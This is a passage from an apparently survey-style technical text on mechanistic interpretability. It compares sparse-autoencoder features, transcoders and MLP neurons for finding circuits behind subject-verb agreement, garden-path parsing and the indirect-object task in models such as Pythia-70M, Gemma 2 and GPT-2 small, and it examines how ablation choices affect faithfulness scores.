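Each v_i is a fixed direction of length 1, which researchers call a feature, and f_i(x) is that feature's activation, which is never negative. The vector b is constant, and the error term ε(x) is whatever the rest fails to reproduce. The SAE computes the feature activations with

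f(x) = ReLU(W_E · (x − b) + b_E)

where W_E and b_E are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If x̂ is the reconstruction, meaning x without the error term, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ · Σ_i f_i(x)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the SAE has to describe each x with few features. Training doesn't specify what a feature should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards from the texts in which the feature is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change when they remove it.

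Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a model with six layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. They trained one on the token embeddings and one each on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. The 19 SAEs have 32,768 features each, or over 600,000 in total, of which about 1,900 are active at a typical token. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, they used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs.

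The error terms in Pythia-70M account for between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on where in the network they are. Marks and colleagues keep them as parts of the circuit, which makes the decomposition exact. Any behaviour that the features don't explain then appears as the effect of an error node, but an error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret.

### From features to a circuit

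The search starts by replacing every activation in the model with the right-hand side of the first formula. The activations keep the same values, but each feature and error term becomes a separate node that an experimenter can patch. In sentences built from a template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two nodes.

The next step is to measure each node's indirect effect, the change in the verb preference m when the node takes its value from the other sentence of the pair. Exact patching needs a separate run for every node. At 1,900 active features per token, a six-token sentence would take over 11,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It takes the gradient of m, which is the rate at which m changes with each node's value, and assumes that this rate stays the same all the way from the original ("clean") value to the patched one:

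IE_atp = ∇_a m |_(a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Attribution patching requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many nodes there are. It is inaccurate when m doesn't change linearly with a feature's activation. Suppose m stays at 0 until the activation reaches 1, then rises by the same amount as the activation. Patching the feature from 0 to 3 raises m by 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

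Integrated gradients is a more expensive alternative that averages the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE_ig = (1/N) · Σ_α ∇_a m |_(a = α · a_clean + (1 − α) · a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here α takes the values 0, 1/N, and so on up to (N − 1)/N, and Marks and colleagues set N to 10. In the example, the ten points are 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. Seven of them lie above 1, where the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 0.7 · 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2. Marks and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did significantly better there, so the team used it for the circuits.

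They then average each node's effect over all the sentence pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value, including nodes that work against the correct verb. Scoring nodes one at a time can make redundant parts look unimportant, as Chen and colleagues described. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* instead optimises a mask that switches features on or off together, and reports smaller circuits that recover more of the logit difference, including for agreement. But features chosen to reproduce the output might do so in a way that the full model doesn't, which is a familiar worry about DAS.

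Finally, the method scores edges. For an edge from node u to a later node d, the estimate is

IE(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

where the middle gradient treats every node between u and d as constant. The purpose is the same as in path patching, to isolate what u contributes through d directly. A second threshold removes the weak edges. The faithfulness score doesn't test the edges, because it only ablates nodes.

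Hanna and colleagues regard gradient estimates of this kind as fast but of lower quality. Their software uses a method that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, which replaces SAEs with transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through sparse features. When the attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, the input to each feature is a linear function of earlier features, so the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated exactly. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a circuit in Gemma 2 2B for "The keys on the cabinet", with a feature that seems to be active at the end of plural subjects. However, these circuits often miss the features that determine where a head attends. This is a serious gap for agreement, because the verb depends on which noun's number the heads carry forward.

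### Four kinds of agreement

Marks and colleagues adapted their sentences from Finlayson and colleagues. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the number of the subject.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
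| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

Marks et al. searched for circuits on one set of sentences and scored them on another, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. On average over the four kinds of agreement sentence, fewer than 100 feature-circuit nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour. The same search on neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

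This comparison favours features in two ways. First, some of the nodes are error nodes, each of which contains as much information as the whole activation vector it belongs to. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such a node to a single neuron is unfair. Second, they use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including those in the residual stream, not only for the hidden units of an MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on the same benchmark.

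In the complement test, removing just a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's preference for the right verb, even with every error node left in place. With neurons, this took hundreds of removals in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B. These few features are clearly important, but a circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete, as the toy example with the stray node showed.

The other claim for features is that people can understand them. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. The volunteers saw the tokens and passages on which each feature or neuron was most active, and the tokens it affected most.

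| Units from Pythia-70M | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |

The raters, described in the paper as crowdworkers, were machine learning researchers from ARENA's Slack channel who were interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues say that this choice of raters certainly influenced the results and that a random sample of people would probably have disagreed more. The raters also tended to describe features by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns", which is a drawback when rating features that matter to agreement. Features scored much higher than neurons, but their score of 62 still indicates only moderate interpretability.

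A task outside grammar provides better evidence that people label features accurately. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged by hand that 55 were irrelevant to the profession (most concerned gender), and deleted those. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Deleting random features had no effect.

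### The circuit for agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues examined one circuit closely, for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has". In Pythia-70M it has 86 nodes in three groups:

- Number detectors are active on the subject, "girl" or "girls". They are in the embeddings and in layers 0 to 4.
- Boundary detectors, in layers 2 and 3, respond to the start or end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase.
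- Verb-form features, in layers 4 and 5, raise the probability of singular verbs or of plural ones.

They describe two pathways through these groups. In one, the number detectors feed the features that promote matching verb forms, whatever comes next in the sentence. The other starts with the same number detectors but also involves the boundary detectors. At "sees", the last word of the clause, attention brings in the number of "girl", and the verb-form features there promote "has".

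The circuit's "boundary detectors" must also vary with the number of the subject. Like ordinary patching, both estimates measure only what differs between the paired sentences, so a feature that responded only to the start of a relative clause would have an effect of exactly 0. Perhaps the boundary features respond to clauses attached to plural nouns, or are slightly more active after one number than the other. Features that combine information about clause boundaries and number would be well suited to carrying number across the clause. But like the studies of heads and neurons, the circuit can't fully explain how the model identifies "girl" rather than "teacher" as the subject.

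The circuit for Gemma 2 2B has 223 nodes and the same general structure. It also has features that track the number of a noun phrase's main noun and stay active on every word until the phrase ends. They promote the matching verb form throughout, most strongly at the last word. This fits what Ferrando and Costa-jussà saw in the original Gemma 2B, where information about the subject's number appeared at words inside the relative clause in the middle layers.

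The Pythia circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit. The model seems to process "near the cars" and "that the managers like" in much the same way, as words separating the subject from its verb. Since the early features mostly respond to particular words, some of this overlap may come from vocabulary the two sets of sentences share.

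The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause overlap less with these two circuits. Marks and colleagues see this as consistent with the two mechanisms that Finlayson and colleagues proposed. But the circuits that Marks and colleagues found suggest a single mechanism with an extra stage when other words separate the subject and verb. In simple agreement and within a relative clause, the verb comes straight after its subject, and the circuit consists of number detectors followed by verb-form features. For simple agreement, many of these features also appear in the longer circuits. The main difference seems to be that the shorter circuits don't have to carry the subject's number across other words.

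### Low faithfulness and large errors

The annotated relative-clause circuits are much less complete than their diagrams suggest. Both have a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning they account for about a fifth of the behaviour, because Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that kept the circuits small enough to annotate by hand. The circuits that explain most of the behaviour are too large for anyone to have labelled every node.

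The low score for 86 nodes is a little surprising, because fewer than 100 were supposed to explain most of the behaviour. But that claim is about an average over four kinds of sentence, and agreement across a relative clause is presumably one of the hardest for a six-layer model. The score also ignores the earliest layers, which contain some of the 86 nodes.

Marks and colleagues evaluate Pythia circuits from layer 2 onwards and leave the earlier layers intact, because features in those layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences contain different words from those used in the search. This is reasonable, since a feature for "girl" is no use in a sentence about an athlete. But the early layers also help register whether a noun is singular or plural, so the score doesn't test whether the circuit can do this part of the task for new nouns.

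The error nodes are a bigger problem. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs does moderate damage to a circuit, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupts the model and limits how faithful any circuit can be. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the same for relative-clause agreement in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the residual-stream errors completely destroyed performance. The SAEs for Pythia-70M showed signs of this sensitivity to residual-stream errors even on ordinary text. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream after layer 2 with its SAE reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.55, although the error was only 4% of the variance. Replacing attention outputs with their reconstructions never raised the loss by more than 0.05.

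A small reconstruction error can contain information that the model needs, particularly in the residual stream, which every later layer reads. A circuit that depends on error nodes can therefore be faithful without being understandable. If 30 features and one large error node reproduce the verb preference, we don't know how much the features contribute.

### Features for ambiguous sentences

Marks and colleagues also have a version of their method that needs no minimal pairs. It estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero on a single input, so a circuit can include a feature even if no second sentence would change it. They used this version to build circuits for behaviours that a clustering algorithm had picked out of ordinary text. For one of these, predicting "to" before an infinitive, they found two mechanisms in Pythia-70M. One set of features is active on words that can take an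 infinitive directly ("They were excited to"), and another on objects that can come before one ("They asked us to"). The researchers present these circuits as examples and say that evaluating them is an open problem.

Hanna and Mueller used this version on garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. They adapted 24 sentences of each kind from an existing dataset and concentrated on two kinds:

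- In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" could be what the politician signed, and a comma can follow. It could also be the subject of the main clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was...", only without the helpful comma.
- In "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" could be the object of "knew", and a full stop can follow. It could also begin a new clause, as in "The guitarist knew the song was too long".

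The study measured the probability of the punctuation mark minus the probability of "was". Pythia-70M gave the comma a higher probability than "was" in the politician sentences, but gave "was" the higher probability in the guitarist sentences. This matches studies of human reading, in which people have less trouble with the second interpretation in sentences like the guitarist one. Changing "signed" to "arrived", which can't take an object, shifted the probabilities in the expected direction. The study excluded a third kind of sentence, "The woman brought the mail", because the model gave little probability to either continuation.

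The vast majority of the features in the Pythia circuits respond to one specific word, such as "the". These have some effect on the prediction although the word is compatible with both readings. The search probably picks them up because it has no second sentence containing the same word to cancel them out. In the upper layers, many features concern sentence structure:

| Feature | Active on | Reading it favours |
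|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, 14907 | Possible ends of subordinate clauses | "The bill" is what the politician signed |
| Layer 4, 8505 | Objects, and nouns in prepositional phrases | The last noun is an object |
| Layer 3, 835 | Subjects of clauses that follow verbs like "knew" | "The song" begins a new clause |

A model with features for subjects and objects has the kind of information it would need to choose the noun a verb should agree with, though Hanna and Mueller didn't test whether the model uses these features for agreement.

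The researchers tested the labels by changing the features directly. In the politician sentences, they set the subject detectors at "bill" to 2.0 and the object detectors to 0, and moved the clause-end signal from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia-70M then preferred "was". The opposite changes made it prefer the full stop in the guitarist sentences, and changing random features had no effect. The same interventions worked on nearly 16,000 more sentences from a larger dataset. This is good evidence that the labels are roughly right, but weaker evidence about how the features normally behave, because 2.0 is several times their average activation. In Gemma 2 2B, the interventions also shifted the relative preference, but the probability of the full stop in the guitarist sentences reached only 0.4%, so other words had probably become more likely than either option.

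### Two readings at once

Psycholinguists disagree about whether people keep one structure in mind or several. Hanna and Mueller studied the same question in Pythia-70M by checking which of the interpretable features in layers 3 to 5 were active on ambiguous sentences. More than half of the features for each reading were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. They conclude that the model represents both readings.

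They also trained probes to predict whether a noun depends grammatically on an earlier verb. On the ambiguous sentences, the probes gave both readings moderate probability. The features that most influenced the probes overlapped substantially with those in the circuits, even though the two searches had different targets.

This is suggestive, but the probes also assigned some probability to both readings of most unambiguous sentences, so some of what looks like a second reading may be noise in the probe. The features need a similar control. If the object detectors stayed just as active on "bill" after "arrived", their activity after "signed" wouldn't show that the model was representing it as a possible object. Hanna and Mueller don't report this comparison.

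The faithfulness of the circuits varies widely:

| Sentences | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| "After the politician signed the bill" | 3.48 (65 features) | 0.23 (182 features) |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | 0.20 (155 features) | 0.07 (179 features) |

These figures treat the lowest layers as given, as Marks and colleagues did. Hanna and Mueller think the score is as high as 3.48 because the circuit omits many features that push the prediction the other way. Their averaging method may also raise the score. Marks and colleagues average the logit differences and then take the ratio, whereas Hanna and Mueller compute a ratio for each sentence and average those. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the empty circuit's score in each of two sentences, while the full model adds 2 in one and 0.1 in the other. The ratios are 0.5 and 10, which average 5.25, but the ratio of the averages is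 0.95. Ambiguous sentences are likely to include some where the full model adds very little.

Reaching a score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma 2 2B, too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller had also found that language models are poor at labelling grammatical features automatically. They argue that the most influential features are enough to answer their questions. This is fair for showing that the model has grammatical features that affect its predictions, since a few examples are enough, but showing that something is absent requires a more complete circuit.

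The last experiment tested how models answer questions about sentences like "The boy fed the chicken smiled". People often wrongly answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", as if the first reading lingered. Gemma 2 2B answered such questions correctly 83.3% of the time for one kind of sentence and 70.9% for the other (Pythia-70M was at chance). Hanna and Mueller built new circuits for the answers, which shared almost no features with the earlier ones (0% and 0.2% overlap). The most influential features in the new circuits promoted "Yes" or "No", and changing the earlier grammatical features hardly affected accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model neither repairs its first reading nor works out a new structure, though they can't rule out the latter.

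The search may have favoured this result because it didn't use minimal pairs. Without them, a feature that pushes towards "Yes" after every question scores highly even if it doesn't help distinguish one sentence from another. Comparing two sentences that require different answers to the same question would cancel such features and could reveal grammatical ones. The Gemma circuit for the guitarist sentences also has a faithfulness of only 0.07, so the comparison left out nearly all of the mechanism that might have overlapped.

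## Sparse features compared with neurons and attention heads

The agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues needed far fewer features than neurons, with "neurons" defined as coordinates of output vectors. This seemed to justify the work of training SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the comparison with the hidden units of the MLPs, and the advantage of features largely disappeared.

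### Before and after the output projection

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same four kinds of agreement sentence, using 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to score it. They ranked units by integrated gradients, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest, varying how many they kept. They did this separately for MLP neurons, for the coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and for the features of public SAEs trained on those three kinds of vector.

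Neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the coordinates of the MLP outputs did. This is surprising at first, because the output contains nothing that the neurons don't. If n_k is the value of neuron k and w_k is the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, then

MLP output = Σ_k n_k · w_k

There are also more neurons to choose from, since each layer of this model has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates.

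A circuit made of neurons can be smaller than one made of output coordinates because a single neuron writes to nearly every coordinate. Suppose the output has four coordinates and one neuron signals a plural subject. Its activation is 2 and its output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so it writes (1, −1, 1, 1). Later layers take the dot product of this output with the same vector and recover the 2. A circuit made of neurons needs only this one neuron, while a circuit made of coordinates needs all four, since each carries 0.5, a quarter of the signal. With 4,096 coordinates, each can carry a much smaller share.

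Arora and colleagues suggest that a single neuron can represent a feature as distinct as "plural" because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Mixing the neurons together would change what the layer computes, so training may favour putting useful features in individual neurons. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The MLP's output coordinates do not form one, because one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get essentially the same model.

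The attribution scores are at least consistent with this. A few neurons have very large scores, so fewer are needed to produce a given effect. The important neurons are also spread across the model's layers, while the important MLP-output coordinates are mostly in the last two. The results in Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar, and quadrupling the number of SAE features in the 2B model made little difference.

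In Llama, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. To close the rest of the gap, the team changed how they ranked units.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

The new method is relevance patching, or RelP. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, present it as a more accurate version of attribution patching, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently at about the same time. The estimated effect of an activation a is

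RelP(a) = (a_patch − a_clean) · ρ_a

where ρ_a replaces the ordinary gradient. To compute ρ_a, the experimenter runs the model normally and then goes backward through a simplified version of it:

| Part of the model | What it computes | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by its size | The size is a constant |
| Activation function | x · σ(x) | σ(x) is a constant |
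| Attention | A weighted sum of values | The weights are constants |
| Gated MLP | A product of two terms | The gradient is halved |

The function x · σ(x), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, shows the effect of freezing σ. At x = −1.28 the function has its lowest value, −0.28, and its slope is zero. If patching moves x from −1.28 to 0, the output rises by 0.28, but attribution patching multiplies the change in x by the slope and estimates no effect. RelP holds σ at its current value of 0.22 and estimates 0.22 · 1.28 = 0.28, which is exact because the patched value is 0. If patching moved x to 2 instead, the true change would be 2.04 and RelP would estimate only 0.71, which is still closer than attribution patching's estimate of zero. RelP would not help with a unit that is completely off in the clean run, because it would keep the unit off.

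The halving prevents double counting. In a gated MLP, a neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. If they are 3 and 2, the neuron's value is 6. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient credits 6 to each, or 12 in total, and halving brings the total back to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked attribution patching and RelP against exact activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. The table gives the two methods' correlations with the exact results, in that order, for four of the models.

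| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP is much better for MLPs and the residual stream, but it is least accurate in Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models and the closest in size to Llama 3.1 8B. A poor ranking would make circuits larger than necessary, but it would not inflate their faithfulness scores, because RelP only chooses which units go into a circuit and the scores come from ablating the real model.

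### How much depends on RelP

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both faithfulness and the complement test in Llama. RelP improved results only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and not at all for those trained on the residual stream, so neurons caught up with the SAEs. RelP also needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten.

The agreement experiment by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues helps to separate the two changes, because it used RelP without moving the measuring point. It followed the earlier set-up for neurons, so these were apparently output coordinates again. The experiment used Pythia-70M, the SAEs of Marks and colleagues and three of the four kinds of sentence. RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients for feature circuits, and more faithful for neuron circuits and for feature circuits without the attention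 and MLP error nodes. Feature circuits were still far smaller than neuron circuits, as in the original comparison.

RelP alone doesn't explain why neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits. In Llama, the hundredfold reduction in circuit size came from changing where neurons were measured, and it also appeared with integrated gradients. RelP accounts for only the final reduction, from nearly as small as feature circuits to equally small. This breakdown is rough because the two experiments used different models.

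### What the 200 neurons leave out

The nodes of these circuits are all MLP neurons, and the experimenters ablated only nodes. The attention heads therefore kept running, including any that carry the subject's number to the verb. A faithfulness near 1 means that 200 neurons account for nearly all of the MLPs' contribution to agreement, but it doesn't show that they form a complete agreement circuit. Yao and colleagues' much smaller circuit for Pythia-1b has 18 neurons and one attention head, and they don't call it complete either.

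The connections are also far from sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, or roughly 100 per neuron, to get above 80% faithfulness. Because they froze the attention weights, their ranking doesn't count a neuron's effect on where a head attends. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze these weights in their own experiments.

Neurons matched SAEs even though the comparison favoured SAEs by letting their circuits include error nodes. Neurons may have had a slight advantage because their activations can be positive or negative, so one neuron can handle both singular and plural, as neuron 2069 does in Gemma 2B. A feature's activation is never negative, so handling both may require a second feature.

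To see whether the neurons can be understood, the team looked through a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". They generally found middle-layer neurons that encode the noun's number at "secretaries" and "near", and late neurons that encode the verb's number at "cars". This fits the earlier studies well. In layer 17, neuron 4140 is active on plural nouns in several languages. In layer 30, neuron 13476 is positive at the end of joined names such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in languages other than English. Neurons of this kind might be a starting point for studying subjects like "Alice and Bob", for which the attempt in GPT-2 small failed.

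People made these interpretations by reading the passages that activate each neuron most. The automatic descriptions were much worse. For neuron 4140, they list qualities and categories on the positive side and the plural suffix on the negative side, which is the wrong way round. Other neurons look like mixtures. One in layer 19 activates negatively on English plural subjects and, less cleanly, positively on Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "can". Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

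### The indirect-object circuit in features

Neurons are little help with the indirect-object task because the known circuit consists mostly of attention heads. A head has no hidden units with their own nonlinearity, so researchers can either treat its output as a whole or split it into learned directions. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to split the attention outputs in GPT-2 small and replaced the MLPs with transcoders.

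As in the transcoder circuits of Hanna and colleagues, fixing the attention weights makes the links between features linear, so the researchers can trace the logit of "Mary" back through the network and drop weak features along the way. They can add up the contributions of what remains without ablating anything, so backup heads don't interfere. They then explain the attention weights separately. Leaving aside normalisation and errors, the score that makes position i attend to position j is

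score(i, j) = Σ_p Σ_q f_p(i) · f_q(j) · (v_pᵀ · W_QK · v_q)

where p runs over the features at i and q over those at j. A large term identifies a pair of features that makes the head look where it does.

The features Ge and colleagues found pass through mostly the same heads as the circuit traced by hand, and they report strong consistency between the two. They list ten heads for four groups of features. Seven are among the 26 heads in the hand-traced circuit, including name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. The other three are 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6. The match is good but partial, since the list doesn't include the third name mover or any negative heads.

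The more interesting result concerns the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", they describe the following steps:

- "Mary" activates a feature for the second member of a pair joined by "and".
- At the second "John", induction features pick up the word that followed the first "John", which is "and".
- At "to", features in the S-inhibition heads use this to direct the name movers to the name after "and".
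- The name movers copy "Mary".

This can't work if the sentence begins "When Mary and John", because the word after the first "John" is now "went" and "Mary" comes before "and". Instead, the feature at "went" indicates that a joined pair has just appeared, the induction features carry that information forward, and the name movers attend to positions with a feature that marks the first mention of an important person or thing. Both sentences use the same heads, so a description in terms of heads would miss the difference.

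This also suggests an answer to a question Wang and colleagues left open about how an induction head can encode a position. The head may carry forward information about the wording around the first "John" rather than its position. That would also explain why lengthening the start of the sentence had no effect on the position signal. If so, the signal should weaken when something other than "and" joins the names, which would be easy to test.

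This account is only a suggestion, though. It is based on two input sentences, and Ge and colleagues call it non-rigorous and warn that it might not generalise to other inputs. They also say that the two circuits consist of completely different features, but in their own list both circuits contain the features for single words and the one for "the previous word was John". They also removed every SAE error from the graph, although in layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the SAEs reproduce only about 80% of the variance in the attention output.

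### Testing features against known answers

It is normally hard to check whether an SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what they are. The indirect-object task is an exception, since Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the circuit keeps track of. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this to build a reference set of features by hand. They approximate each activation in the circuit as

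a ≈ ā + u_IO + u_S + u_order

Here ā is the average activation, and the other terms stand for the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which of them comes first. The vector for "Mary" as indirect object is the average activation over all prompts where Mary has that role, minus ā. To change Mary to Alice inside the model, one subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the one for Alice.

Such an edit gave the same prediction as swapping in the real activation more than 80% of the time, everywhere it was tested. (This is weak evidence for the subject's name, because the unedited model mostly gave that prediction anyway.) So a good description with three features per activation exists, and the question is whether an SAE finds it.

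They trained some SAEs only on indirect-object prompts and others on ordinary web text, then compared both with the reference. When they replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, the task-trained SAEs did noticeably worse than the reference, and the web-text SAEs did worse still. For the editing test, a greedy search chose which features to remove and add for each prompt, regardless of their meaning. With up to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could switch the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, which in many cases meant replacing most of the activation. The web-text SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose feature directions were fixed at random.

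That last comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the random directions were trained on exactly the right sentences. These prompts are a tiny part of what an SAE trained on web text has to describe. Makelov and colleagues also didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, and they used only one model and one task.

The features did better on interpretability. A feature passed the test if a simple property, such as "the indirect object is Mary", held when the feature was active and not otherwise. Many features in both kinds of SAE passed, and their properties matched the heads' known roles. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the interpretable features often preserved much of the model's performance. An SAE can therefore describe fairly accurately what a head does, even if it is not a good tool for changing what the head does.

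Two of the failures are instructive because they don't look like ordinary noise. Both occur in the queries of name mover 10.0, which contain both names and their order:

- The SAEs found features for the indirect object's name but hardly any for the subject's, although removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer. When the researchers artificially shrank them, features for the subject began to appear.
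- The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on a subset of prompts with no obvious meaning. The splits were similar across training runs beyond chance, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, a large enough set of random features can even achieve a lower training loss than the two correct ones.

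The first failure matters for anyone using SAEs to find a circuit, because a signal missing from the features ends up in the error term, and the circuit will appear not to use it. The second failure means that more training or data may not help, because the objective itself can favour the wrong answer.

### Which units to use

For agreement, neurons now look like the better starting point. They are the model's own units, so there is no error term, and they work on any checkpoint without further training. SAEs take a lot of compute to train. Ge and colleagues used 36 SAEs and 12 transcoders for GPT-2 small, and each SAE took 20 hours on an A100 GPU. Feature circuits are about the same size as neuron circuits, and they leave part of the behaviour unexplained in error nodes.

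The argument for sparse features is strongest in attention outputs and the residual stream, where there are no neurons to study instead and a single vector can contain two names and their order. Hand-built features do better there than features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but only when a researcher already knows which variables to look for, and nobody had thought to look for "the name after *and*". Researchers can use an SAE to find candidate variables like this one, then test them by other means.

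It is less clear that features are easier to understand than neurons. Features scored about twice as high as neurons in the ratings that Marks and colleagues collected, but those neurons were also output coordinates, and Arora and colleagues didn't repeat the ratings with hidden neurons. Because the measuring point changed the size of the circuits so much, the old scores probably underestimate how readable neurons are. Still, mixed neurons like the one in layer 19 suggest that features would keep some of their lead.

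## Re-measuring the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit

For agreement, moving the measuring point changed a circuit's size about a hundredfold. A circuit's faithfulness score can be just as sensitive to the method, and the best-studied case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads recover 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues re-measured the circuit with small changes to the ablation and got some scores well over 100% and others below 0%. Other researchers have since tested the circuit statistically, searched for it automatically and checked how stable such searches are.

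### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues break an ablation experiment down into six choices:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads, neurons, sparse features | Heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, whole paths | Nodes |
| What value to insert | Zero, noise, a mean, the value from another prompt | A mean |
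| Which token positions to distinguish | None, or those in the circuit's definition | Those in the definition |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a normal run |
| Which parts to change | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it. An edge connects one component to one later component. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can ablate a single edge by replacing a head's contribution to the input of one later head without changing it elsewhere. A path is a chain of edges from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left paths out of their experiments.

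The direction matters because it determines whether heads outside the circuit can contribute to the answer. Suppose the experimenter runs a three-name sentence, in which no name is the right answer, and gives the circuit's heads the values they had on the normal sentence. Those values also reach heads outside the circuit, which may then help produce "Mary". Those heads can't contribute if the experimenter instead runs the normal sentence and ablates everything outside the circuit.

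### From 87% to over 100%

In their main comparison, Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied three of the choices. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Inserting values from a single three-name sentence (resample ablation) gave lower scores than inserting a mean, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when they ignored the positions in the circuit's definition.

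Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads at specific positions, so the closest test of their claim is position-specific edge ablation. In that test, the circuit's median faithfulness score was well over 100%. A circuit that scores 120% differs from the model as much as one that scores 80%, so the high score is not a success.

The paper doesn't explain why edge ablation gives a higher score than node ablation, but the negative name movers may be responsible. Node ablation preserves every connection between heads in the circuit, while edge ablation preserves only the listed ones. The negative name movers respond to the name movers' output. If the list omits that connection, edge ablation removes it, so the negative name movers suppress "Mary" less and the score rises. Adding the connection to the list and repeating the measurement would test this.

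Wang and colleagues averaged over a reference set of about seven three-name sentences per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as this number grows. An average over seven sentences still contains a seventh of whatever is particular to each one, including its names. Resample ablation is the extreme case, equivalent to averaging over one sentence. Leftover information about irrelevant names may therefore explain the low scores for both small reference sets and resampling.

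If John gives the drink, the circuit also scores higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John". This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that the same heads use different features for the two orders.

### Averages and single prompts

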